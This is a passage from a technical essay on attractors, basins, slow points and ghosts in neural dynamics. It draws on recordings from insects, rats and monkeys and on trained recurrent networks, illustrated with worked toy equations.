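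Kenyon cells also respond mainly during the transients, when the odour starts and ends. In response to 10-second pulses, 20 Kenyon cells fired on average 0.49 spikes per second during the first second of the odour and 0.24 during the first second after it ended. Over the last eight seconds of the odour, when their input was in a steady state, they fired only 0.059 spikes per second, close to the 0.045 they fired without any odour.

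Synchrony alone might explain why the Kenyon cells fall silent after the first transient, even if the later activity is no worse as a code. Projection neurons fire in closer synchrony during that transient, and Kenyon cells are especially sensitive to synchronous input. Over the second after odour onset, the Kenyon cells' firing correlated at 0.83 with the rate of synchronised spikes from projection neurons but only at 0.42 with the projection neurons' average rate. On either explanation, the readout happens during the transient. *Ensemble Response in Mushroom Body Output Neurons of the Honey Bee* reports that in honeybees, too, output neurons of the mushroom body respond faster than the odour pattern develops in the antennal lobe.

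### Fixed points that move with the odour

Mikhail Rabinovich and colleagues proposed an influential theory of how these paths arise, called winnerless competition, in which activity passes along a chain of saddles. The state lingers near each saddle before moving on to the next, so one group of neurons after another becomes active. In the original version, the sequence continued for as long as the odour did, which the steady states contradict. In later versions the chain can end in an attractor, and Mazor thought the theory was still the one most consistent with the recordings. *Modelling Odor Decoding in the Antennal Lobe* proposes a chain of this kind and suggests that it could contain as few as four or five states.

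Buckley and Nowotny (2012), in *Transient dynamics between displaced fixed points*, offered a simpler explanation. They reduced a biologically detailed model of the antennal lobe to equations for firing rates and chose conditions in which the network has a single fixed point that attracts every state. An odour moves this fixed point, which moves back when the odour ends, and the transients are the network's activity as it travels between the two positions. They showed that this accounts for the inhibition that often follows an odour, the difference between activity with and without an odour, and how the representation keeps an odour's identity across different durations and intensities.

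A moving fixed point does not by itself explain why odours are easiest to tell apart early on. In a linear network with symmetric connections, two odours that start from the same baseline drift steadily apart, and their separation is greatest at the end. To get an early peak, activity has to overshoot. The following system, in which y slowly follows x and inhibits it, is an example:

dx/dt = −x − 4y + u,  dy/dt = 0.2(x − y).

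The input u is +1 for one odour, −1 for another and 0 for clean air. Each constant input gives one fixed point, at x = y = u/5, whose basin is the whole plane. When the first odour arrives, x climbs to 0.59 at t = 1.38, while the inhibition is still building up, then settles at 0.2. The second odour produces the same response with the sign reversed, so the two values of x are 1.18 apart at the peak but only 0.4 apart at the fixed points. If the first odour is then removed, x falls to −0.39 before returning to zero, an undershoot like the inhibition seen after real odours.

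On this account, basins of attraction do not help distinguish odours. The fixed points can be used to predict where a long response will end, but not the state at readout after a short sniff or how far apart the states for different odours are at that time.

The recordings do not yet show which of the two theories is right. *Data-driven inference of network connectivity for modeling the dynamics of neural codes* shows activity in an insect antennal lobe heading towards an odour-specific fixed point and returning to baseline when the input stops. But the study projected the recordings onto two axes, and a chain of saddles ending at the same place could look much the same in that projection. Activity following a chain should slow down near each saddle. Mazor's speed measurements are averages over five odours, which could hide slowdowns that occur at different times for different odours. Measuring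 speed for one odour at a time, on single trials, would be a better test.

### A choice read at a threshold

Basins have a larger part in theories of choice, where the same starting state and nearly the same input can lead to opposite answers. In the standard attractor model, which Xiao-Jing Wang proposed in 2002 as a network of spiking neurons, one population of neurons favours "left" and another favours "right". Each excites itself and suppresses the other. Kong-Fatt Wong and Wang reduced the network in 2006 to two variables, s₁ and s₂, which measure how far each population has activated its slow excitatory connections. With time in seconds,

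ds₁/dt = −s₁/0.1 + 0.641(1 − s₁)r₁,

where r₁ is the first population's firing rate. This rate increases with the input current, I₁ = 0.2609s₁ − 0.0497s₂ + 0.326 + the stimulus current. The equations for the second population are the same with the subscripts exchanged.

An ambiguous stimulus gives both populations the same current, and the model then has two attractors with a saddle between them. With a standard stimulus current of 0.0208, the calculated firing rates at each attractor are about 33 spikes per second for the winner and 1 for the loser. The model's choice is set by whichever population first crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 15 spikes per second, the winner is at less than half its final rate when it crosses.

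A basin map usually predicts the choice correctly despite this early readout, because by the time one population reaches the threshold, the other is normally well suppressed and the state is far from the separatrix. This resembles reading the sign of x in the double well. The map becomes less reliable if the threshold is so low that noise can carry a population across it while the state is still near the separatrix.

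The map leaves out reaction time, which is half of the data in experiments where animals answer as soon as they are ready. As in the double well, two trials in the same basin can have very different delays.

### Inferring the flow from rats

Luo and colleagues tested this model and two related ones against recordings from 12 rats doing their click task. Each rat held its nose in a central port for 1.5 seconds, and random clicks played on both sides for the last 0.2 to 1 second. The two sides together averaged 40 clicks per second, split 39 to 1 on the easiest trials and 26 to 14 on the hardest. A correct turn earned the rat a drop of water.

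Probes recorded hundreds of neurons at once in six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions. From the neurons whose firing depended on the choice, Luo and colleagues estimated the equation

dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise.

Here z stands for a few hidden variables that the neurons share, u marks the clicks, and F is an artificial neural network with no built-in assumption about attractors. The model predicts each neuron's firing rate from a baseline fitted beforehand plus a weighted sum of the hidden variables. Training fits the weights and F together to the recorded spikes. Two hidden variables were enough. In a representative session, the final value of z predicted the rat's choice on 89.7 per cent of trials left out of the fit.

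The irregular clicks make it possible to separate two influences on z. F(z, 0) gives the autonomous dynamics, meaning the motion without a click, and F(z, u) − F(z, 0) gives the extra motion that a click causes. Early in a trial, autonomous motion was slow in every direction, and clicks caused most of the motion. In the representative session, the average path was nearly straight for the first 330 milliseconds. Later, autonomous motion dominated, in a direction largely at right angles to the one in which the clicks had pushed z, and further clicks had little effect. This change was consistent across rats and sessions.

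### Three attractor hypotheses

Luo and colleagues compared three hypotheses with this flow. In the first, the standard model, two attractors lie at the ends of a one-dimensional path of slow motion, and evidence pushes the state along the path. The second replaces the path with a line attractor, a continuous line of resting states, and puts a point attractor at each end for a final choice. The third also has a line attractor, but clicks push the state off the line at an angle, and non-normal dynamics convert that push into movement along it.

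All three hypotheses require the network to pull activity towards a line from the start of the trial. The inferred flow had no such pull, since the autonomous motion was slow in both dimensions at first, and individual trials spread out instead of following the average path. The third hypothesis can produce curved average paths like those in the rats, but these paths turn too early because the network pulls the state strongly back to the line as soon as a click moves it away.

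Luo and colleagues replaced the flexible network with a nine-parameter formula that can express any of the three hypotheses. With so few parameters, the formula should have predicted new data better if one of the hypotheses were right. But across 27 sessions, the flexible network predicted the average responses better.

This is good evidence against these three arrangements, but not against attractors in general. Luo and colleagues point out that attractors could lie somewhere other than at the ends of a slow line. Along the average path, the flow resembles the standard model, with an unstable point at the origin and autonomous motion that becomes stronger further out. A two-dimensional basin map, with slow motion around the boundary and fast motion away from it, could fit the same recordings.

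### When a rat makes up its mind

Luo and colleagues suspected that the change of regime was the moment of commitment. To find when it happened on single trials, they built a simpler model, based on the established drift-diffusion model of choice. A single variable adds up the clicks, with noise, until it reaches a bound on the left or the right, where it stays regardless of further clicks. Luo and colleagues added one feature to this model: every neuron switches to a second weight when the variable reaches the bound, which changes how the neuron's firing reflects the variable.

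The fitted model gives the probability, at each moment in a trial, that the variable has already reached a bound, given the clicks, the spikes and the rat's choice. Luo and colleagues defined the commitment time as the moment this probability passed 0.8. They found a commitment time in 34.7 per cent of trials, and it was not locked to the start or end of the clicks or to the movement.

The finding that later clicks have no effect on the choice comes from 9,397 of 55,057 trials. Luo and colleagues kept only trials in which the commitment time was at least 0.2 seconds after the clicks began and at least 0.2 seconds before they ended, so that there were enough clicks on both sides of it. When they aligned these trials to the commitment time and regressed the choice on the clicks, the weight of the clicks dropped abruptly to zero at that time. When they aligned the trials to the start of the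 clicks instead, the change was smooth, because the rats committed at different times. The average paths in many studies of choice may curve smoothly for the same reason, since sharp turns at different times average out to a gentle bend.

The test depends partly on the model, because the clicks and the choice help to estimate the commitment time, and the model assumes that clicks after that time don't affect the choice. But clicks and choice alone give only a rough estimate, so most of the precision comes from the neural recordings. As the model also predicted, rats made more errors on trials with no detectable commitment, and commitment was easier to detect when the evidence was strong. Overall, however, commitment was detected less often than the model predicted.

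In some of the remaining 65 per cent of trials, the rat may have committed without the method detecting it. In others, the clicks may have ended before the rat committed. For these trials, the model takes the choice from the sign of its variable at the end of the trial, whatever the variable's value, so even this model of commitment sometimes relies on an uncommitted state.

Where commitment did occur, it came while the network's state was still moving, as the autonomous motion was taking over. That motion was strongest at the edges of the region the data covered. The double well behaves the same way. From a start at 0.01, its state moves fastest at t = 4.26, just after its commitment time of 4.06 for pushes below 0.5.

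### Barriers in monkey premotor cortex

*The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues, 2025) supports an explanation based on attractors. The study analysed recordings from two monkeys' dorsal premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare arm movements. The monkeys looked at a checkerboard of red and green squares and touched one of two targets to report the more common colour. The checkerboard did not change during a trial, and the monkeys could answer whenever they were ready.

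Genkin and colleagues described the state of the decision by a single variable x, which follows

dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t),

where ξ is random noise and D sets its strength. The potential Φ is a landscape in which x tends to slide downhill. A trial starts at a point drawn from a distribution of initial states and ends when x reaches a boundary on the left or right. Each neuron has its own tuning curve, which converts x into a firing rate and can have any shape. The method estimates the landscape, the initial states, the noise and the tuning curves from the spikes, without choosing among ready-made models.

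The fit succeeded for 184 of 216 neurons, and nearly all of these had the same kind of landscape. It sloped almost evenly from the starting region down to the boundary for the correct choice, and a single barrier stood between the starting region and the boundary for the wrong choice. Easy checkerboards produced a steeper slope and a higher barrier than hard ones, which fits the monkeys' faster and more accurate answers on the easy ones. The neurons' average responses looked very different because their tuning curves differed, not because the neurons followed different dynamics.

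In one dimension, the top of a barrier is a separatrix. The starting states were the same for all checkerboards, but the barrier always lay on the side opposite the correct answer. The stimulus therefore determines the answer by moving the boundary past the state, much as a moving fixed point does for odours. Errors happen when noise carries x over the barrier. Because the checkerboard is constant, a map drawn at constant input is appropriate. It predicts the correct choice on most trials, and with the noise included it can also give the probability of an error.

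Genkin and colleagues' evidence for the barrier is how well their model accounts for the spikes during the trial. For single neurons, it explained a median of 28 per cent of the variation in spike times in one monkey and 20 per cent in the other. Most of what it left unexplained matched independent estimates of the spikes' randomness. Predicting the monkeys' choices well would not be enough to establish this landscape, because the predictions were just as accurate when straight-line approximations replaced the fitted landscapes and tuning curves.

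### The state before the stimulus

Recordings from the same two monkeys suggest that a single variable is an incomplete description. In *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics*, Boucher, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 996 single neurons and small groups of neurons from the dorsal premotor cortex during the checkerboard task. The difficulty of the checkerboard explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in one monkey's reaction times and 1.5 per cent in the other's. Part of the remaining variation depended on the state of the neurons before the checkerboard appeared. That state predicted how fast the monkey would respond, but not which side it would choose. It also reflected the previous trial, and activity developed more slowly after an error than after a correct answer.

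Varying the starting point of a single decision variable does not easily reproduce this. A start nearer the left boundary would make left choices both faster and more frequent, so activity before the stimulus would predict the choice. The starting states must differ in a direction that changes the speed of the decision without bringing the state closer to either answer. Even a completely accurate map of the boundary between left and right can miss this direction.

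Luo and colleagues have a candidate for such a direction in rats. They speculate that slow motion along the commitment axis early in the trial lets earlier trials influence the decision separately from the clicks. But their suggestion concerns the choice, while the effect in the monkeys was on speed. In related work on monkeys, *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) describes separate components of activity for the choice, for the urge to decide, and for the transition from deliberation to commitment, which also favours more than one dimension.

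### One dimension or two

Although their conclusions differ, Luo and colleagues and Genkin and colleagues both find that neurons with very different average responses share a simple underlying process, and that averaging over trials conceals it. In both studies, activity flows away from an undecided region towards one of two outcomes.

The rat and monkey results differ on the shape of that process. In the rats it needs two dimensions and turns abruptly, whereas in the monkeys it follows a single curve. Part of the difference could come from the methods. Luo and colleagues required each neuron's firing rate to only rise or only fall with the hidden variables. If the neurons instead had humped tuning curves for a single variable, this method might show changes in that variable as motion in two dimensions. However, they report that single trials filled the two-dimensional space, which would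 not happen if activity followed a single curve.

The tasks also differ, in that a checkerboard shows all its evidence at once, while clicks have to be added up over time. Genkin and colleagues' method has no separate term for input that arrives during a trial, and Luo and colleagues note that it would need one to analyse the click task. Fitting both data sets with flexible tuning curves and explicit inputs would show whether the turn comes from the animals, the task or the analysis.

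### Attractors beyond the edge of the data

Neither study recorded activity coming to rest at an attractor. Luo and colleagues show their flow only where at least 50 of 5,000 simulated trajectories went, and the state is still moving at the edges of that region. Genkin and colleagues end each trial at a boundary, where the landscape still slopes downhill.

A modified double well shows how much this matters. It keeps dx/dt = x − x³ for x between −0.5 and 0.5, but everywhere else the state moves outwards at a constant speed of 0.375. The modified system has no attractors, because x grows for ever in one direction or the other. If every trial ends when x reaches 0.5 or −0.5, the two systems produce the same trajectories, choices and reaction times, with or without noise, so no amount of data from such trials could distinguish them.

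Both systems have the same boundary at x = 0, and the boundary is enough to predict choices. A study that finds a barrier has therefore found the part of a basin map needed for that prediction, even if the attractors are missing. But the barrier alone doesn't show what would happen if the trial went on, for example whether the choice would survive a long delay. To find that out, the experimenter has to record during the delay. When Genkin and colleagues checked their method on recordings from mice that had to remember a choice before acting on it, the landscape did contain three separate valleys within the range of the data.

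A recording also cannot establish that the flow is autonomous. In the rats, "autonomous" means only that no click was playing. The recorded regions still received signals from the rest of the brain, and if those signals vary with the network's state, a fitted flow cannot separate their effects from those of local connections. Luo and colleagues suggest that input from the midbrain may trigger the switch at commitment, as it seems to do in mice when they are cued to move. If so, the late flow is partly a response to that input, and the recorded network might have no attractors of its own for the two choices. One way to test this would be to silence the midbrain input in the middle of a trial.

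## A network trained to decide by context: slow points or a slow manifold

Researchers know every connection of an artificial network and control all its inputs, so they can calculate its attractors even in regions that no trial reaches. Yet two analyses of networks trained on the same decision task differ. In one, evidence adds up along a line of resting states, while in the other the network has two basins whose boundary moves with the input.

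### One display, two questions

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues showed two macaques a display of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether the monkey should judge the dots' prevailing direction of motion or their prevailing colour. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets, and the correct target for the same dots could change with the cue.

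Mante and colleagues tested whether the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the circuit that makes the choice. They used 1,402 recordings from single neurons and small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to direct eye movements. Strong but irrelevant motion changed the population's activity more than relevant motion of medium strength did, although it had almost no effect on the choice. The results for motion were similar in both monkeys, but those for colour were clear in only one.

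To find out how a circuit could ignore an input it receives, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a version of the task. Two inputs represent the motion and colour evidence. Each takes a new random value at every time step, around a mean that gives the direction and strength of the evidence. Two further inputs, set to 0 or 1, indicate which feature to judge. The output is a weighted sum of the units' activity. Training pushed it towards +1 or −1 at the end of the stimulus, depending on the sign of the relevant evidence. The choice is the sign of the output at that readout time, whether or not the network has settled.

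### A line and a selection vector

Mante and colleagues switched off the sensory inputs and searched for fixed points in each context. They found many, arranged roughly in a line, with an attractor for one choice at each end. At every point along the line, one eigenvalue of the Jacobian was close to zero and the others were strongly negative, so displacements along the line persisted while others quickly decayed. They called this an approximate line attractor. Evidence moves the network's state along the line, and the state's position stores the running total.

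A brief pulse of motion evidence pushed the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. What differed was the relaxation afterwards. In the motion context it carried the state further in the same direction, and in the colour context it undid the movement. This is non-normal dynamics again, and the final displacement depends on the left eigenvector, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. A simplified version of the two-neuron memory network from Stroud and colleagues shows how this works when the context sets the weight k:

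dx₁/dt = kx₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂.

The x₁ axis is again a line of resting states. If a pulse moves the state from the origin to (a, b), the state eventually settles at x₁ = a + kb, so the selection vector is (1, k). Suppose a motion pulse is (1, 1), a colour pulse is (1, −1), and k is 1 in the motion context and −1 in the colour context. Both pulses initially move the state by 1 along the line. In the motion context, the motion pulse ends at 2 and the colour pulse at 0. In the colour context, the motion pulse ends at 0 and the colour pulse at 2. The context changes the direction of the selection vector but not the line or the inputs.

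Two variants of the network show that this kind of selection does not require a particular set of attractors. Mante and colleagues trained one only on strong evidence and without internal noise, and it developed a saddle between two attractors instead of a line. They trained the other to reproduce the running total for one choice, plus a steady push towards that choice to represent urgency. It had a single attractor in each context, where trials for the favoured choice ended. Trials for the other choice ended at different places depending on the strength of the evidence. In all three networks, an input moved the state along the slow direction only to the extent that it projected onto the selection vector.

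### How to find a slow point

Mante and colleagues found their line with the method of Sussillo and Barak, which minimises q, half the squared speed. The search starts from many states that the network visits in normal operation and adjusts each one to lower q. To find fixed points, it continues until q is zero to within a very small tolerance. To find slow points, it can stop as soon as q falls below a chosen threshold. The analyst then linearises the dynamics around each accepted point x_s:

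d(δx)/dt = F′(x_s)δx + F(x_s).

Here δx is the displacement from x_s, and F′ is the Jacobian. The last term is zero at a fixed point, but at a slow point it is a constant drift. Sussillo and Barak found it negligible in practice. They require the linear term to be larger than both the drift and the omitted curvature terms. At a slow point, this can hold only at intermediate distances, because the drift dominates close to the point and curvature dominates far from it.

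Along a line attractor, the criterion is hard to meet at any distance. The eigenvalue in that direction is close to zero, so the linear term almost vanishes and the drift may account for most of the motion. The near-zero eigenvalue is also weak evidence that the line consists of resting states. The gradient of q is the transposed Jacobian multiplied by F, so the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue wherever q has a local minimum above zero. A search that converges to such a minimum will therefore find a zero eigenvalue even in a slow region with no fixed point.

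How much the drift matters depends on the threshold and the length of the trial. A threshold on q limits the speed to √(2q). For a network trained to average its last two input pulses, Sussillo and Barak used a threshold of 10⁻⁴ to map the slow points and 10⁻⁷ to choose starting states for long simulations. These thresholds limit the speed to 0.014 and 0.00045 per unit of time. Over a typical trial of 30 units, a state drifting at the limit would move 0.42 or 0.013. If the slow direction were slightly unstable, with an eigenvalue of 0.1, the drift would speed up and the distances would be about 2.7 and 0.085. Sussillo and Barak also ran the network for 1,000 units, long enough for the drift to become visible. The apparent plane of resting states contained only two fixed points.

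The same calculation applies to the context task. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained 20 networks of 100 units on this task, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The evidence lasts 750 milliseconds, or 75 time constants, so the two thresholds would allow drifts of about 1.1 and 0.034.

These distances can be compared with the effect of the network's internal noise, which moves every unit by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.01 in each 1-millisecond step. Over 750 steps, along a direction in which nothing pulls the state back, these movements add up to a standard deviation of about 0.27. If q is less than about 7 × 10⁻⁶, the drift is smaller than this, and a slow point is hard to distinguish from a fixed point on a single trial. For trials ten times as long, the limit on q would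 be ten times lower.

### From a line of points to a curve through one point

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) avoids the threshold by starting from a true fixed point and calculating the slow curve that passes through it. It applies this method to a 100-unit network trained on the context task. Valerio Mante, a lead author of the original study, is a co-author.

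Their method relies on invariant manifolds, which are curves or surfaces that a trajectory never leaves once it is on them. Many invariant curves can pass through a fixed point in the same direction. A spectral submanifold is the smoothest of them. For example, consider

dx/dt = −0.4x,  dy/dt = −y + x².

Every curve y = 5x² + C|x|^2.5 is invariant and tangent to the x-axis at the origin, the only fixed point. Unless C is zero, the curve's third derivative is infinite there, so the spectral submanifold, the smoothest of these curves, is y = 5x². A state's vertical distance from this curve shrinks as e^(−t), while x shrinks only as e^(−0.4t), so after a short time the equation for x alone describes the motion well.

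Marraffa and colleagues fitted polynomials to simulated trajectories of the trained network to obtain both the curve and the motion along it. Since neither has to be linear, one curve can pass through several fixed points. A fifth-order model reproduced test trajectories with a normalised error of about 0.03 when the sensory input was on and about 0.05 when it was off.

With the sensory input off, they found one stable fixed point in the region where trials start. Trajectories quickly reach its slowest spectral submanifold, a curve, and then move slowly along it towards the fixed point. Because every state on this stretch of the curve changes slowly, a search that accepts points below a speed threshold can return a row of them, although only one is at rest. If the input stayed off long enough, any running total stored there would decay to the same value. The network also has an attractor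 for each choice at zero input, but the state does not enter their basins before the stimulus.

Marraffa and colleagues then held the relevant evidence, s₂, at different constant values between −0.15 and 0.15. Between −0.015 and 0.020, the layout changes through four saddle-node bifurcations, in which an attractor and an unstable fixed point either appear together or merge and vanish. Outside this interval, the central attractor is gone and a single unstable point separates the basins of the two choices. The attractors for the choices stay in place, but the unstable point moves with s₂, so the correct choice has the larger basin and the network starts inside it. Marraffa and colleagues also estimated the boundary away from the curve by finding where neighbouring trajectories separate fastest.

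Varying the irrelevant evidence barely changed the motion along the curve. In another test, Marraffa and colleagues gradually shifted the context inputs from one feature to the other while the two features favoured opposite choices. The starting state changed basins halfway through the shift.

### An input that points the wrong way

At s₂ = 0.036, medium-strength evidence favours the positive choice, but when Marraffa and colleagues projected the input onto the slow curve, it pointed towards the negative choice. The network still chose correctly because its state was in the positive basin. They concluded that the choice depends on the state's position relative to the boundary and is not determined by the projected direction of the input.

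Two variables can reproduce this situation:

dx/dt = −0.1x + 1.1x³ − x⁵ + y − s,  dy/dt = −y + 2s.

Here x is the position along the slow curve, y is a fast variable and s is the evidence. The coefficients are invented, but they give a similar layout. At s = 0 the system has attractors at x = −1, 0 and 1, and the boundaries between their basins cross the x-axis at about −0.32 and 0.32. The network starts at the origin, in the middle basin, so the zero-input map predicts that it will never choose.

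With s = 0.036, the middle attractor no longer exists. The remaining attractors are at x = −0.98 and x = 1.02, with an unstable point at −0.45, and the origin is in the positive basin. The input vector is (−s, 2s), so its x-component points towards the negative choice. At first x moves in that direction, reaching −0.011 at t = 0.7, but y is growing and pushes x in the positive direction. x returns to 0 at about t = 1.5 and passes 0.5 at about t = 17 on its way to the positive attractor. The basin map for the network with this input present correctly predicts the positive choice.

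The result is compatible with the selection vector. Marraffa and colleagues compute the coordinate along the curve by orthogonal projection, and Mante and colleagues had already found that an input's projection onto the line does not predict how strongly the network integrates it. In the two-variable example, the selection vector near the origin is about (1, 1.1), and its dot product with the input is about 1.2s, which has the correct sign.

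### Why the boundary moves

The two explanations are in fact closely related. Suppose that a small constant change in the evidence adds Bδs to the velocity and moves a fixed point by δx. At the new fixed point the velocity must again be zero, so F′δx + Bδs = 0. Multiplying by the left eigenvector l, whose eigenvalue is λ, gives

l·δx = −(l·Bδs)/λ.

At the unstable point between the two basins, λ is positive, so evidence with a positive projection onto the selection vector moves that point in the negative direction and enlarges the positive basin. If λ is small, the point moves a long way. Irrelevant evidence is orthogonal to the selection vector and does not move the point in this direction, so only relevant evidence moves the boundary. The equation is a local approximation and fails at a bifurcation, where λ reaches zero.

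This is a good defence of basins as an explanation of where the network ends up. It shows how a small input can change the outcome, and it covers the part of the trajectory too far from any fixed point for a linear approximation. It also fits an example from Krause and colleagues, who simplified a trained network by keeping only the leading components of its connection matrix. With 60 components the network still made both choices correctly, but with 61, all trajectories for one choice in one context went to the wrong endpoint. The flow had changed substantially only in the region that the state crosses at the start of a trial, and the later dynamics did not correct the error. If the basin boundary passes close to the starting state, a small local change can have this effect.

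But the defence depends on redrawing the phase portrait for each input. Marraffa and colleagues could not fit a single polynomial model to the whole range of s₂, because the unstable fixed point to which they attached the curve does not exist at every value in that range. They did establish that an attracting slow curve persists across the range, even through the bifurcations. What an analyst can infer about the choice from this curve depends on which fixed points lie on it at the current input.

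Another network in the same study shows that finding the correct attractors is not always enough to predict a network's output. This network has 256 units and must remember an angle during a delay. Earlier researchers had described its memory as a ring attractor, a closed loop of resting states. Marraffa and colleagues found that the loop contains only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable, and that the state drifts slowly along the loop from the unstable point to the stable one. Motion along the loop is about a hundred times slower than motion towards it, so the network can retain an angle through the delay even though the loop's single attractor would eventually erase it. A basin map correctly predicts that erasure but not the angle that the network outputs.

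### If the trial is short

The decision network may also have to produce its output before its state is near an attractor. In the two-variable example with s = 0.036, suppose a device reads the sign of x when the evidence stops. The sign is wrong until the evidence has lasted about 1.5 units of time. As in the double well, it becomes correct long before the state arrives at the attractor.

The result is different if the device waits until long after the evidence has stopped. Switching off the evidence restores the middle attractor and its basin, so the state must already be past the zero-input boundary, allowing for the push that remains in y. If the only possible change is that the evidence stops early, the commitment time for the late answer is therefore about 11 units. If the evidence lasts for 5 units, the network would answer correctly at once, but after a long delay it would be back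 in the undecided state.

Predicting the late answer requires two maps. The map for s = 0.036 shows where the state is heading while the evidence lasts, and the zero-input map shows whether it will keep going afterwards. In the trained network, one could stop the evidence at different times and compare the output at the stopping time with the output after a long delay. The evidence duration at which the two begin to agree would show when the choice becomes independent of further evidence.

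### If the evidence is noisy

Maps drawn at constant input also leave out the fluctuations that make the task difficult. In training, the evidence given to the networks of Krause and colleagues took a new random value every millisecond, with a standard deviation of about 1 and a mean of 0.03, 0.12 or 0.5 in either direction. At the medium strength, the fluctuations were about eight times as large as the mean. At the weakest strength, an ideal observer that added up all 750 values would still choose wrongly in about 21 per cent of trials. With only the first 100 values, it would be wrong in about 38 per cent at the weakest strength and 12 per cent at the medium one. A map drawn at the mean input gives the same prediction for every trial, so it cannot explain which trials end in errors.

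The weakest evidence, ±0.009 on the scale that Marraffa and colleagues use, lies inside the interval where the four bifurcations occur. The network may therefore still have a central attractor at that strength. The two-variable example does have one, and for s = 0.009 its state settles there, at about x = 0.10. A readout of the sign of x would then give the right answer, even though the state never left the middle basin and the map shows no transition to either choice.

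Marraffa and colleagues include noise only as a small, bounded disturbance inside the network. With this noise, each fixed point becomes a trajectory that wobbles around its old position, and the slow curve moves with it. They illustrate this for the period before the evidence begins. This does not show that the mean input determines the choice when the evidence itself fluctuates strongly. On such trials the network has to average many values before it moves far towards either choice, and slow motion along the curve makes this possible. The variant that Mante and colleagues trained on strong evidence without internal noise needed little averaging, which may be why it developed a saddle instead of a line. So for noisy evidence, the approximate line attractor better describes the early part of the trial, and the two basins describe what happens once the state has moved well to one side.

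Recordings from monkeys do not show that the brain uses either arrangement. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found that linear models driven by external inputs accurately captured prefrontal responses within each context. In one model, the recurrent dynamics changed between contexts and the computation relied on transient amplification. In another, the inputs changed slightly instead, and the model performed equally well. A linear system cannot have two separate attractors, so these responses do not require separate basins for the two choices, although such basins could exist outside the range of the data.

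The input may also change within a trial even when the display does not. In Mante and colleagues' monkeys, the signals for motion and colour faded before the dots disappeared, whereas in the trained network they lasted as long as the input. Mante and colleagues suggest that the brain weakens the sensory input to the prefrontal cortex after reaching a decision. If so, a map drawn for a constant input would be wrong for the later part of the trial.

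## Networks that remember by lingering where no attractor exists

A network can also hold a memory in a region that contains no fixed point. The state enters the region, slows down and eventually leaves. If the answer is due before it leaves, the lack of an attractor does not affect the output.

### The ghost of a fixed point

The simplest system that behaves this way is

dx/dt = m + x².

If m is negative, there is an attractor at −√(−m) and an unstable fixed point at √(−m), which marks the edge of the attractor's basin. When m rises through zero, the two points vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation, as the central attractor of the context network does when the evidence gets stronger. For positive m, every state moves to the right and eventually escapes to infinity, but its speed is only about m near x = 0, where the vanished points have left a slow region called a ghost.

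The solution is x = √m·tan(√m·t + c), where c depends on the initial state. The tangent runs from minus infinity to infinity as its argument grows by π, so the whole passage takes π/√m. That is 31 time units for m = 0.01 and 314 for m = 0.0001. The state spends nearly all of this time close to the origin, taking 29 and 312 units, respectively, to go from −1 to 1. Making m a hundred times smaller makes the passage ten times as long.

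When m = −0.0001, a state that starts at x = −0.01 stays there because that point is the attractor. When m = 0.0001, a state that starts at the same point creeps to the right and escapes at t = 236, but after 30 units the two states are still less than 0.005 apart. In a task that lasts 30 units, the ghost therefore can't be distinguished from the attractor unless the readout resolves differences that small, even though only the basin map for m = −0.0001 shows an attractor at the remembered state.

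Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, note that ghosts have no generally accepted definition and propose one with three conditions. The speed must have a minimum above zero, no trajectory may stay in the region forever, and a small change of parameters must turn the slowest point into a saddle-node. The third condition is impractical to check directly, so their software checks whether an eigenvalue of the Jacobian changes from negative to positive along the slow stretch, as it should if the condition holds. In the example the Jacobian is 2x, so neighbouring states draw together before the origin and spread apart after it.

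In a model of competing corals and algae, the software found two slow stretches on one trajectory and attributed only the second to a ghost. The first was a passage near a saddle, where the eigenvalues keep their signs. Koch and Nandan could not prove that every ghost produces a change of sign, and they expect noise and fast-changing inputs to interfere with the test. The test also works only if the state leaves the ghost during the recording, because the first half of the passage, where trajectories converge, looks like the approach to an attractor.

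### Learning to wait

In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) studied how training produces ghosts. In their delayed-activation task, a network must output 0 for a time T and then 1 for another T. The equation above can do this if x starts at 0 and the output switches to 1 when x passes a high threshold. Escape from x = 0 takes π/(2√m), half the time of the full passage, so the correct value of m is π²/(4T²), or about 0.00025 for T = 100.

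The basin map does not help predict this output. The map is the same for every positive m, but at ten times the correct value of m the output switches after 32 units instead of 100. Below a quarter of the correct value, the escape takes longer than 2T, so the output stays at 0 for the whole trial. The output also stays at 0 when m is negative, because an attractor then holds the state. The map changes only at m = 0, and crossing that value therefore has no effect on the output.

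The same equation explains why such networks often learn suddenly. The error hardly changes with m when m is far too large, then falls steeply as m approaches the correct value. Below a quarter of that value, the error is flat and there is no gradient to descend, so a training step that overshoots into this range ends the learning. Dinc and colleagues calculated that the largest safe learning rate shrinks as T⁻⁵, or as T⁻⁴ if the error is averaged over the trial.

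They then trained networks of 100 neurons whose connection matrix had rank one, so a single variable describes each network's activity. In the network they examined, this variable had exactly one fixed point throughout training. The ghost appeared away from that point, without any bifurcation, just as the error dropped. At a higher learning rate, a saddle-node bifurcation did occur, and the network got stuck giving the wrong answer.

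A rank-two network learned to wait after receiving one of two cues and then report which one it had received. Early in training it formed an attractor for each answer and responded correctly but too soon. Later it formed a ghost for each cue, and these delayed the response. The basin map correctly predicts which response the network will make, but not when. A network with no restriction on rank delayed its response with a ghost for one cue and a long, curved path for the other.

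### Slow points or a cycle

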